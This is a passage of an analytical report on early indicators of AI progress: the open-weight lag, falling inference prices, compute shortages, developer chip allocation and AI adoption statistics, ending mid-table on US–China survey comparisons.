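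Developers' own publications also contain some clues. Mowshowitz notes that before METR's report, the documents Anthropic releases with its models had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for a Haiku model. A careful reader could therefore have known most of METR's headline finding by October, but not how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

Public contests and company publications cannot replace access to a laboratory's records. Repeating the assessment at OpenAI or Google, with the same baseline period and kinds of data, would add the most. If the factor there were near 2, with AI as the main cause, a slow baseline at Anthropic could no longer explain the result. If it were 1.2, the 1.4 figure for all developers would look like a better guide to the overall pace of AI.

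## What does the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones reveal?

Outsiders can measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones without anyone's permission, by giving both the same tests. The lag is the number of months since the leading models first reached the best open-weight model's current level. Most estimates from 2026 range from three to eight months, depending mainly on the tests.

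The lag shows how easily followers catch up, which affects whether a lead is worth paying for. But it can stay at four months while the leader doubles its pace, so a government that relies on it to judge how fast the frontier is moving could miss the start of a period of rapid AI progress.

### How researchers compute a lag

The simplest method, used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December no better open-weight model had come out, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows daily until a new open-weight model cuts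 it, estimates taken only on release days are shorter than averages over a whole year.

Epoch AI averages the lag over longer periods and allows for errors in its scores. In October 2025, it found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by about three months on average since January 2023. In May 2026, it used a slightly different method and found an average lag of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one.

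Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 had not caught up with Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag was at least five months when it came out. If the 1.9-point difference is within the margin of error, the two models count as equal and the lag is shorter.

Epoch also measured the capability gap, which averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11). At its usual pace, the frontier took almost seven months to rise 8 points, which is closer to the strict estimate of six months than to the published four. The gap may be slightly exaggerated, though, because the highest of many uncertain scores is usually partly due to luck.

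The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that followers fell further behind. The October estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with an interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag has also varied a lot. In 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model on Epoch's index until OpenAI released o1-mini.

### Six lags for one model

The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups measured how far it lagged behind closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests for *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covered only cyber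 skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

| Source | Tests | Closed model it matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim | Standard coding benchmarks | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
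| CAISI | All subjects together | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Simulated attacks on networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |

The lag is longest on the longest tasks. One AISI simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats these simulations as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether models stall because they lack a particular cyber skill or because they lose track of long plans. If long plans are the problem, an index built from short questions will understate the lag in the kind of work that automated AI research requires.

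### Training for the test

Open-weight models tend to look better on public benchmarks than on private ones. In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model appeared about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks in its developer's report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which were private. On a public test of high-school mathematics, DeepSeek V4 scored 97%, compared with 92% for Claude Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

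A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how much later open-weight models reached the same scores as closed models. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks.

Two other problems could account for some of the difference between public and private benchmarks. People who run private benchmarks often use independent hosting services for Chinese models, so that the developer never sees the questions, and a badly configured service can lower a model's scores. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests, which would make the lag look too long. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 on its own servers and reproducing one of the developer's published results. CAISI's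 own result suggests that much of the difference is real.

Saturated public tests mislead even if nobody trains for them, because a much weaker model can score about as well as the leader. Private tests of difficult work are therefore the better guide for governments, although they cost more to build and need regular replacement.

### Distillation and computing power

Distillation lets a follower skip much of the leader's trial and error by training on the best of the leader's answers. But the follower can copy only the outputs it can get from the leader's product, so it gets little help with tasks the leader's model refuses and none from models the leader keeps to itself.

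Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, may be an example. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls it "somewhat distilled" and guesses that it was about six months behind the frontier. He thinks it was closer in post-training, which shapes how a model answers and acts, than in pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text. That pattern would be expected if Moonshot had trained it on other models' answers.

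The results for Kimi K3 were very uneven. It beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of building web interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week after the launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported tests of how well models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The best closed models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running their own code on the target, in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

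The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. Safeguards on the public versions of closed models block many requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on their answers would have few good examples to learn from. This is plausible but unproven, because the joint assessment did not examine how Moonshot trained the model.

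Computing power limits followers less than one might expect. Mantell and Stewart report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet in Epoch AI's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, scores within two points of it. By Epoch's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, the developer of Kimi K2.5, Moonshot, trained it with about one-eleventh as much computing power as GPT-5 required. The leader uses computing power to discover what works, and by the time a follower starts, algorithms are better and some of the leader's methods are known.

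The shortage of chips could matter much more once AI does AI research. A follower that copied the leader's best model but had only a seventh as many chips could run about a seventh as many automated researchers. Its lag might be short at first and then grow quickly.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the lag moves in cycles. It divides the history of language models into three eras, in which developers mainly scaled up their models, then taught them to reason, and then turned them into agents. At the start of each era, a closed developer jumps ahead, and other developers then work out what it did and narrow the gap. The paper found that the time open-weight models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. Three eras are very few to base a trend on, and the leaders kept improving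 while the followers caught up with that first model.

Other measurements differ on the trend. On the index that yaroslavvb used, the lag fell from almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest in January 2025 and then grew. The choice of tests probably explains much of this disagreement, since CAISI put the same V4 Pro model eight months behind. DeepSeek conceded a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

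The lag in cyber skills did shorten for a time. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of Epoch's index. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the lag grew again after July. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the lag has "broadly held" since July.

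Some commentators thought Kimi K3 had nearly ended the lag. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI". Raschka puts Kimi K3's lag at 95 days, and two months later Mozilla still estimated that Chinese open-weight models were about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

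For 2026 as a whole, open-weight models' lag behind closed ones is roughly three to four months on general public benchmarks and six to eight months on more demanding tests. The true lag is longer still, because closed developers have stronger models that they haven't released.

### How a constant lag can hide an acceleration

If $L(t)$ is the leader's capability at time $t$ and $F(t)$ is the follower's, the lag $\ell$ and the capability gap $g$ satisfy

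$$L(t-\ell)=F(t),\qquad g=L(t)-F(t)$$

While open-weight and closed models improve at the same steady pace, the capability gap between them is that pace multiplied by the lag. When the closed models speed up, the gap can widen even if the lag stays the same.

The table below uses illustrative rates. The leader and the follower have both been gaining 2 points a month and are 8 points apart, so the lag is four months. In month 0 the leader's pace doubles to 4 points a month, while the follower's stays at 2.

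| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 108 | 96 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 116 | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 132 | 108 | 24 | 6 |
| 12 | 148 | 116 | 32 | 8 |

The score gap starts to widen at once, but the lag doesn't change for four months because the follower is still reaching scores that the leader passed before speeding up. After month 4, the follower is reaching scores that the leader passed at double speed, so the lag grows too. After a year, the lag has doubled and the gap has quadrupled.

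If the follower also doubles its pace in month 4, perhaps by copying the methods that sped up the leader, the gap stays at 16 points and the lag at four months. A government that tracked only the lag would never learn that the frontier was moving twice as fast. Officials should watch both, because the gap shows the acceleration early and the lag later shows whether the follower has sped up too.

Something similar happened on a small scale in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five days after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude scored 368 on the index Raschka used, and Kimi scored 337. The gap in scores widened that day, but the lag in time grew by only one day, as usual.

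CAISI's scale converts points into the odds that a model solves a given task, which are easier to interpret than points on an index. By that measure, GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times DeepSeek V4's in spring 2026.

### What a short lag is worth

The lag helps to answer the second of Sullivan and Feldman's three questions, whether it is easy or hard for others to catch up. It provides little evidence about their first, whether progress leads to superintelligence or levels off. If a lag of about four months is equally likely in either case, its likelihood ratio is 1, and observing it shouldn't change a government's estimate of which will happen.

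A growing lag is slightly more informative. In a fast world, where the leader's AI speeds up mainly the leader's own research, the lag might have a 40% chance of doubling within two years. In a slow world that chance might be 25%, since tighter export controls or better defences against distillation could also double the lag. Seeing it double would then raise the chance of a fast world from 30% to 41%.

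In a slow world, a short lag favours an adoption-first strategy. A developer that spends billions to be four months ahead has little time to profit from its lead, and a cheaper model that is slightly behind will satisfy many customers. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the United States, which has bet on frontier models, could be losing ground to cheaper open ones, which many foreign firms already use.

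Even a four-month lag could be decisive in a fast world, and a few months already mattered for security in 2026. AISI describes the lag in cyber skills as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can use the same abilities without safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3, despite its lag, used security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The danger can therefore grow even if the lag stays constant, because the abilities that become freely available grow with the frontier.

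### When does a lead become permanent?

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models when a temporary lead in AGI turns into lasting economic dominance. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead feeds on itself and no realistic policy lets the follower restore the balance in time. The model follows three gaps between two blocs of countries:

- **Technology quality:** how capable each bloc's AI systems are.
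- **Deployment:** how much of its economy's work they do.
- **Hardware:** how many systems it has the chips, data centres and energy to run.

Some versions of the model add a gap in ordinary capital, such as factories and equipment. The difference in income per person is then

$$\ln\frac{y_L}{y_F}=\alpha\,\Delta\kappa+(1-\alpha)(\Delta x+\Delta z)$$

Here $y_L$ and $y_F$ are the leader's and follower's incomes per person, $\Delta\kappa$ is the gap in capital per person, $\Delta x$ the gap in technology quality and $\Delta z$ the gap in deployment, all in logarithms. The number $\alpha$ is capital's share of output. Hardware affects income by limiting deployment.

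Quality and deployment count equally in this formula, which gives some support to adoption-first strategies. If capital is equal, $\alpha$ is one-third and the leader's technology is 1.5 times as good, the leader's income is about 1.3 times the follower's. The follower can cancel that advantage by deploying enough AI to have 1.5 times the leader's effective labour per person, counting people and AI together.

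Whether the blocs converge or diverge depends on how the gaps between them affect one another. The gaps narrow as knowledge spreads and followers imitate leaders. But better AI is worth deploying more widely, wide use yields experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. For example, if the gaps in quality and deployment start out equal, imitation closes 30% of each every year, and each gap adds 20% of its size to the other, both shrink by 10% a year. If each adds 40% instead, both grow by 10% a year, even though imitation alone would close both.

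Sytsma examines four cases, in which capital responds quickly or slowly to differences in productivity and hardware does or doesn't limit deployment. Divergence is possible in all four. Slow investment gives the follower time to catch up. A hardware shortage holds back the leader at first, but it becomes a barrier to the follower if the leader uses its profits to buy chips faster than the follower can.

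In Sytsma's model, self-improving AI can lead to dominance, but so can deployment and reinvestment alone. A follower can delay or prevent dominance that comes from deployment and reinvestment, especially if it acts while the gaps are small, but it can do little once self-improving AI has produced a large gap.

A short open-weight lag is evidence that quality spreads quickly, but it doesn't measure deployment or hardware. China could stay four months behind in models and still fall steadily behind in income because it has far fewer chips. Sytsma therefore recommends tracking how fast deployment grows, how heavily each side invests in hardware, and how much wide use improves the models.

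The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, so it describes what may happen after AGI and is a poor guide to a world where AI progress is slow and people remain essential. Sytsma shows that dominance is still possible when AI replaces people only imperfectly. But the model also assumes that AI works reliably and stays under control, and many of its quantities are so uncertain that it is more useful for identifying dangerous combinations than for estimating how likely they are.

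### Is China racing or following by choice?

A follower may be four months behind because it can't go faster, or because it finds copying cheaper than leading. A follower by choice could close some of the distance soon after changing its mind, while one that lacks chips could not. The lag looks the same in both cases, so governments need separate evidence about a rival's intentions.

They also need to distinguish China's lag from the open-weight lag. Raschka found that on 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The open-weight lag on that date was therefore the Chinese model's lag. Some Chinese developers also keep models closed, but in spring 2026 this made little difference to China's lag, because Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch's index, below the open-weight Kimi K2.6.

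Investment evidence suggests that at least some Chinese companies are racing. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic and open-weight frontiers. Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion. By mid-July its valuation had risen to $65 billion, according to CAISI, and it planned a second listing in Shanghai to raise more capital. Its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, so investors were valuing it at about 600 times annual sales in expectation of future growth.

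A high share price lets a company raise money for chips and staff, but it doesn't show that the company is spending on research. The size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more direct evidence. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than any recent flagship from Moonshot's Chinese rivals. A company content to sell cheap copies would have less reason to build a model this large and expensive to run.

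None of this shows that the Chinese state has chosen a frontier-first strategy. Private companies can race while their government concentrates on adoption, and ChinaTalk's account, described earlier, puts China ahead in adoption and behind in self-improvement. Official statements about AGI are weaker evidence than spending, because they are easy to make and a government could keep praising adoption while racing in secret. They would be stronger evidence if they came with a budget, a deadline, or an order reserving scarce chips for a few labs.

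An order to stop publishing model weights would be an especially strong sign, since it would give up foreign users to protect a technical secret. It would also lengthen the open-weight lag while China's models kept improving. Officials who watched only the lag could mistake the start of a Chinese race for a sign that China was falling behind.

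## What does a collapse in the price of running AI models show?

Since 2023, the cost of getting a given benchmark score from an AI model has fallen about 13-fold a year. Prices would probably fall quickly whether AI progress was slow or fast, so the collapse gives a government little evidence of which is happening. It shows that firms, schools and hospitals will soon be able to afford abilities that few customers can pay for today, which matters a great deal to an adoption-first state.

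People often confuse three prices. The price of a fixed level of ability is what a buyer pays this year for the same result as last year, usually from a newer and smaller model. The price of the best model is what its developer charges per million tokens. The cost of a finished task depends on that charge, how many tokens the model uses, how often it fails, and how long a person spends checking the result. In recent years the price of fixed ability has collapsed, the best models' price per token has fallen slowly, and the hardest tasks AI can do have become more expensive.

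### How fast the price of fixed ability falls

In early 2025, Epoch AI tracked the cheapest models that matched well-known models' scores on six benchmarks. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Phi 4 scored 53% at 12 cents per million tokens. The price of matching GPT-4's score on this test fell 40-fold a year, and the price of matching other scores fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. But these were prices per token, and reasoning models generate far more tokens per answer than GPT-4 did.

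*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimated the cost per question on five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill. The lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% each quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on maths and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles. Prices fall fastest when an ability is new, by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports that electricity, batteries, computing and DNA sequencing never became cheaper this quickly.

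Their most striking example is a 725-fold price drop in under 18 months. In January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and OpenAI's small model GPT-5.6 Luna later matched it for $0.0004 a question. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that Luna launched in June 2026 at $6 per million output tokens and that OpenAI cut this to $1.20 on 30 July. At the launch price, $0.0004 would have bought at most 67 output tokens, too few to reason through a hard science question. The comparison therefore almost certainly uses the reduced price, which means that a factor of five in the drop came from OpenAI's decision to cut prices.

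Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, fitted a regression to prices from April 2024 to November 2025:

$$\log(\text{price})=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score})+\beta_2\,t$$

Here the price is the cost of running the whole benchmark, $t$ is time, and $\text{logit}(\text{score})$ is $\log(\text{score}/(1-\text{score}))$. $\beta_2$ is the change in price over time for models with the same score. Among the models that offered the best value when they appeared, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on competition maths (5.3 to 25.9).

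The evidence is much weaker for software engineering, the work closest to automated AI research. On SWE-bench Verified, the price fell by an estimated factor of 4.7 a year, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the data can't rule out a rise. Confident statements about the price of a fixed level of ability are therefore justified mainly for exam questions.

List prices per token fall far more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that they halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, so both fall by less than half each year. Flagship models show a similar pattern. On a mix of three input tokens to one output token, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a much better model than GPT-4, cost $11.25 per million tokens in June 2026, less than a third of GPT-4's price three years earlier.

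### Why it falls

Gundlach and colleagues' figures for GPQA Diamond can be split into three factors. Chips that deliver the same performance become about 30% cheaper each year, which makes a result 1.43 times cheaper. The price fell 4.6-fold a year among open-weight models, where competition between hosting companies already keeps prices close to cost. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a factor of about 3.2 for better algorithms. The remaining factor of 1.15 is the difference between open-weight models and all models, and probably reflects shrinking profit margins on closed ones:

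$$1.43\times 3.2\times 1.15\approx 5.3$$

For maths-competition problems, the same calculation gives about 2.5 for margins, so competition between sellers matters more in some markets than in others. Woolf's account of Luna supports this. Without the price cut, Luna would have been worse value than the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task.

Better algorithms include distilling large models into smaller ones and training models to reason in fewer words, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Another technique is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is quicker than writing them one by one. Distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in practice, though, so the measured fall in price probably exaggerates the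 real one.

Some of the fall may also be temporary. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors let AI companies sell at a loss, which no price series corrects for. If investors covered less of these losses, prices could rise with no change in the technology.

### Why the hardest tasks cost more

While the price of a given level of ability fell, the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Record-setting models are larger and reason for longer. Agents raise the cost further because they call the model again after every step. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, reports 20 to 100 calls per task.

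Each call usually includes everything the agent has done so far. If an agent takes $n$ steps and each adds $k$ tokens to the record, the model processes

$$T=k\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total, so ten times as many steps need almost a hundred times as many tokens. The table gives an invented case with 8,000 tokens per step, in which the price per token falls tenfold in a year while agents progress from tasks of seven steps to tasks of 70.

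| Task | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven steps, last year | 224,000 | $10 | $2.24 |
| Seven steps, this year | 224,000 | $1 | $0.22 |
| 70 steps, this year | 19.9 million | $1 | $19.88 |

The old task now costs a tenth as much, but the hardest task agents can do costs about nine times as much as last year's hardest did. Developers usually charge less for text the model has already processed. With the 90% discount that OpenAI and Anthropic both offered on such text in 2026, the cost of the hardest task still rises 3.4-fold, from $0.73 to $2.49.

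An agent can be more expensive to run on a longer task and still cost much less than a person. If a person earns $100 an hour and takes one hour for the short task and ten hours for the long one, the agent costs about 2% as much as the person in both years.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects costs like these to persist. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mostly by letting models make good use of longer answers, which customers pay for every time. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any particular ability soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the total cost. Each token cost roughly three times as much, so anyone watching only the price per token would have concluded that AI was getting more expensive.

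Checking is often the largest expense. If each attempt costs $c$ to run and $v$ to check, and succeeds with probability $p$, a usable result costs $(c+v)/p$ on average. If the seven-step task succeeds half the time and checking each attempt takes $15 of someone's time, a tenfold fall in token prices lowers the cost of a usable result by only 12%, from $34.48 to $30.44. Raising the success rate to 80% would lower it by 37% with no change in token prices. For most employers, reliability therefore matters more than token prices.

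### Is the world running short of computing capacity?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's stock of Nvidia Blackwell chips could produce at the end of 2025 if all of them ran Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate uses a model of how long a chip takes to read a request and write the answer, adjusted to fit 111 real test runs.

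The number of tokens the chips could generate depends heavily on the length of the request. They could generate 20 billion output tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for the 25,000 tokens typical of coding agents, and only 500 million for 128,000. This capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year. The researchers estimated that demand could be 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second if all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple. Token counts at Google and worldwide suggested that demand was growing about tenfold a year.

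At those rates, demand grows almost three times as fast as capacity. For requests of 25,000 tokens, it would overtake the Blackwell chips' capacity on both estimates, though the timing is less certain, ranging from about five months on the high estimate to just over three years on the low one.

Later figures suggest that supply and demand both grew faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, although raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion in a year. That 46-fold rise overstates the growth in useful work, because agents, which reread their own work many times, went from 19% to 79% of the traffic.

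Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of access to the best models while everyday users move to smaller ones. Anthropic had already reduced customers' quotas at peak hours. A government with an adoption-first strategy could therefore see AI become cheaper for schools and more expensive for engineering firms in the same year.

### How much falling prices say about the speed of progress

Suppose the price of running a model with a given level of ability has a 95% chance of falling at least fivefold over the next year in a fast world and an 85% chance in a slow one. If the price falls that much, the chance of a fast world rises only from 30% to 32%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 13%. A stall would be more informative because it could mean that developers could not make models any smaller without losing that ability.

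The price trend also seems not to have changed when the ECI began rising faster in early 2024. Roodman and Bye's coarser evidence suggests that prices have fallen at about the same rate since late 2021.

The part of the price fall that comes from better algorithms would be a clearer sign, since automated research should speed it up. If algorithms alone now make a result 3.2 times cheaper each year, doubling that pace would make it about ten times cheaper each year. But Gundlach and colleagues' interval for the 3.2 figure runs from 1.5 to 6.8. If a second estimate were equally uncertain, even a doubling of the pace would fall just short of the usual threshold of two standard errors.

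Falling prices are a better guide to the timing of adoption. In an illustration from Epoch AI, building the web interface for a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If prices fall tenfold each year, the same job costs $500 two years later, or $2,000 if they fall fivefold each year. A ministry that expects such declines should avoid long contracts at today's prices and spend early on the training and record-keeping its staff will need whatever the price.

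### Would a rising premium say more?

In a fast world, a slightly better model might be worth much more to the companies that use it, and they would bid up its price. This would raise the premium for the newest models, which is their price divided by the price of cheaper models that do most of the same work.

In 2026 the premium was large but showed no clear trend. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that mid-tier models delivered 90% of a flagship's capability at one-sixth of the cost. *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an anonymous automated analysis of 358 models, found that closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones. Its estimate of the annual change in that ratio ranges from a 23% fall to an 86% rise, and it does not adjust for capability.

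OpenAI's prices show how easily this sign could mislead. In June 2026, output from Sol cost five times as much as output from Luna. Five weeks later it cost 25 times as much, but only because OpenAI had cut Luna's price and kept Sol's at $30. A shortage of chips could raise the premium in a slow world too. If a doubling of the premium had a 50% chance of happening in a fast world and a 35% chance in a slow one, seeing it would raise the chance of a fast world from 30% to 38%.

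### Would developers keep scarce chips for themselves?

A developer that turned away paying customers to give its own research more chips would provide much stronger evidence. It would be giving up certain income because it expected faster research to be worth more. If a developer had a 40% chance of doing this in a fast world and 8% in a slow one, seeing it happen would raise the chance of a fast world to 68%. This sign could also appear months before better models reached the public.

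Heavy spending on research isn't enough evidence by itself. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than serving users, and agents weren't yet doing much of the work. The share going to research would have to rise while customers were queueing. Officials would also have to rule out other reasons for holding back a model, such as safety concerns or a government request.

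AI developers' use of their own agents is growing quickly. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at public prices, rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI found that this spending was doubling roughly every month.

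A laboratory's own use of agents could grow from a trivial share of its computing to a dominant one within a few months. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 researchers who each use $600 of agents' work a day, and it spends $40 billion a year on computing, about Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026. The agents' work comes to about $440 million a year, or 1% of that budget. If it doubled every month for six more months, it would reach $28 billion a year, or 70%. The true share would be lower, because a developer's own costs are below its public prices, but the laboratory would soon have to choose between running more agents and serving its customers.

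Outsiders can't see how a company divides its chips, but they can estimate how many it has. Epoch AI calculates that most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier developers. If research suddenly became far more valuable, those developers could outbid other users for existing chips long before factories could make many more. A rapid rise in their share of computing power would be weaker evidence of this than a decision to turn customers away, since they might want the chips to serve more customers. But officials could track that share from chip sales and the power use of data centres.

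## Do adoption and economic figures speak early enough to guide strategy?

Governments already count how many firms use AI, how much those firms produce and how many people they employ. An adoption-first state can use these figures to judge how its strategy is going. They mostly come too late to help a state spot a fast world early, because firms have to buy a new AI system and reorganise their work around it before it changes what they produce. AI developers' revenue changes earlier, but it is easy to misread.

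### What the adoption figures count

The main official source on AI adoption by businesses in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks whether a business used AI in the past two weeks. The Bureau writes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers about once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

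In November 2025 the Bureau broadened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18%. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* records a rise on the new wording from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in early October 2026. Then a presidential executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the questionnaire. The next two readings were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name does not seem to have confused many people, but anyone comparing 2025 with 2027 will have to allow for two breaks in the series.

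This survey counts all firms equally, regardless of size, and larger firms use AI more. Willison's averages for early October are 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 21.1% for those with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found a rate of 18% around the end of 2025 when firms were counted equally, and 32% when they were weighted by number of employees.

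Other sources count people or payments. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey that asks individuals whether they use generative AI at work. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index showing how many customers of Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, pay an AI company. The index misses free tools and AI built into other software, and Ramp's customers may be keener on new software than most firms. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) uses anonymous data from devices that run Microsoft products to estimate how many people aged 15 to 64 in each country used a generative AI product during the quarter, adjusting for internet access and the kinds of device people own.

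| What the source counts | United States | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% | To 1 November 2026 |
| The same, in proportion to employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| People aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI | 33.0% | Second quarter of 2026 |
| People who use generative AI at work | About 41% | November 2025 |
| Ramp customers that paid for AI | More than 50% | September 2026 |

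In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found an even higher figure, with 69% of firms using AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

None of these rates measures how heavily people use AI. A firm that replaces one chatbot subscription with a hundred agents still answers yes when asked whether it uses AI. The Census rate rose by about 40% in the eleven months to October 2026, while OpenRouter's traffic grew 46-fold in a year. The rise in traffic is still much larger after a large discount for agents rereading their own work.

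### Is China or the United States ahead?

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares three surveys, and their results all differ.

| Survey | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
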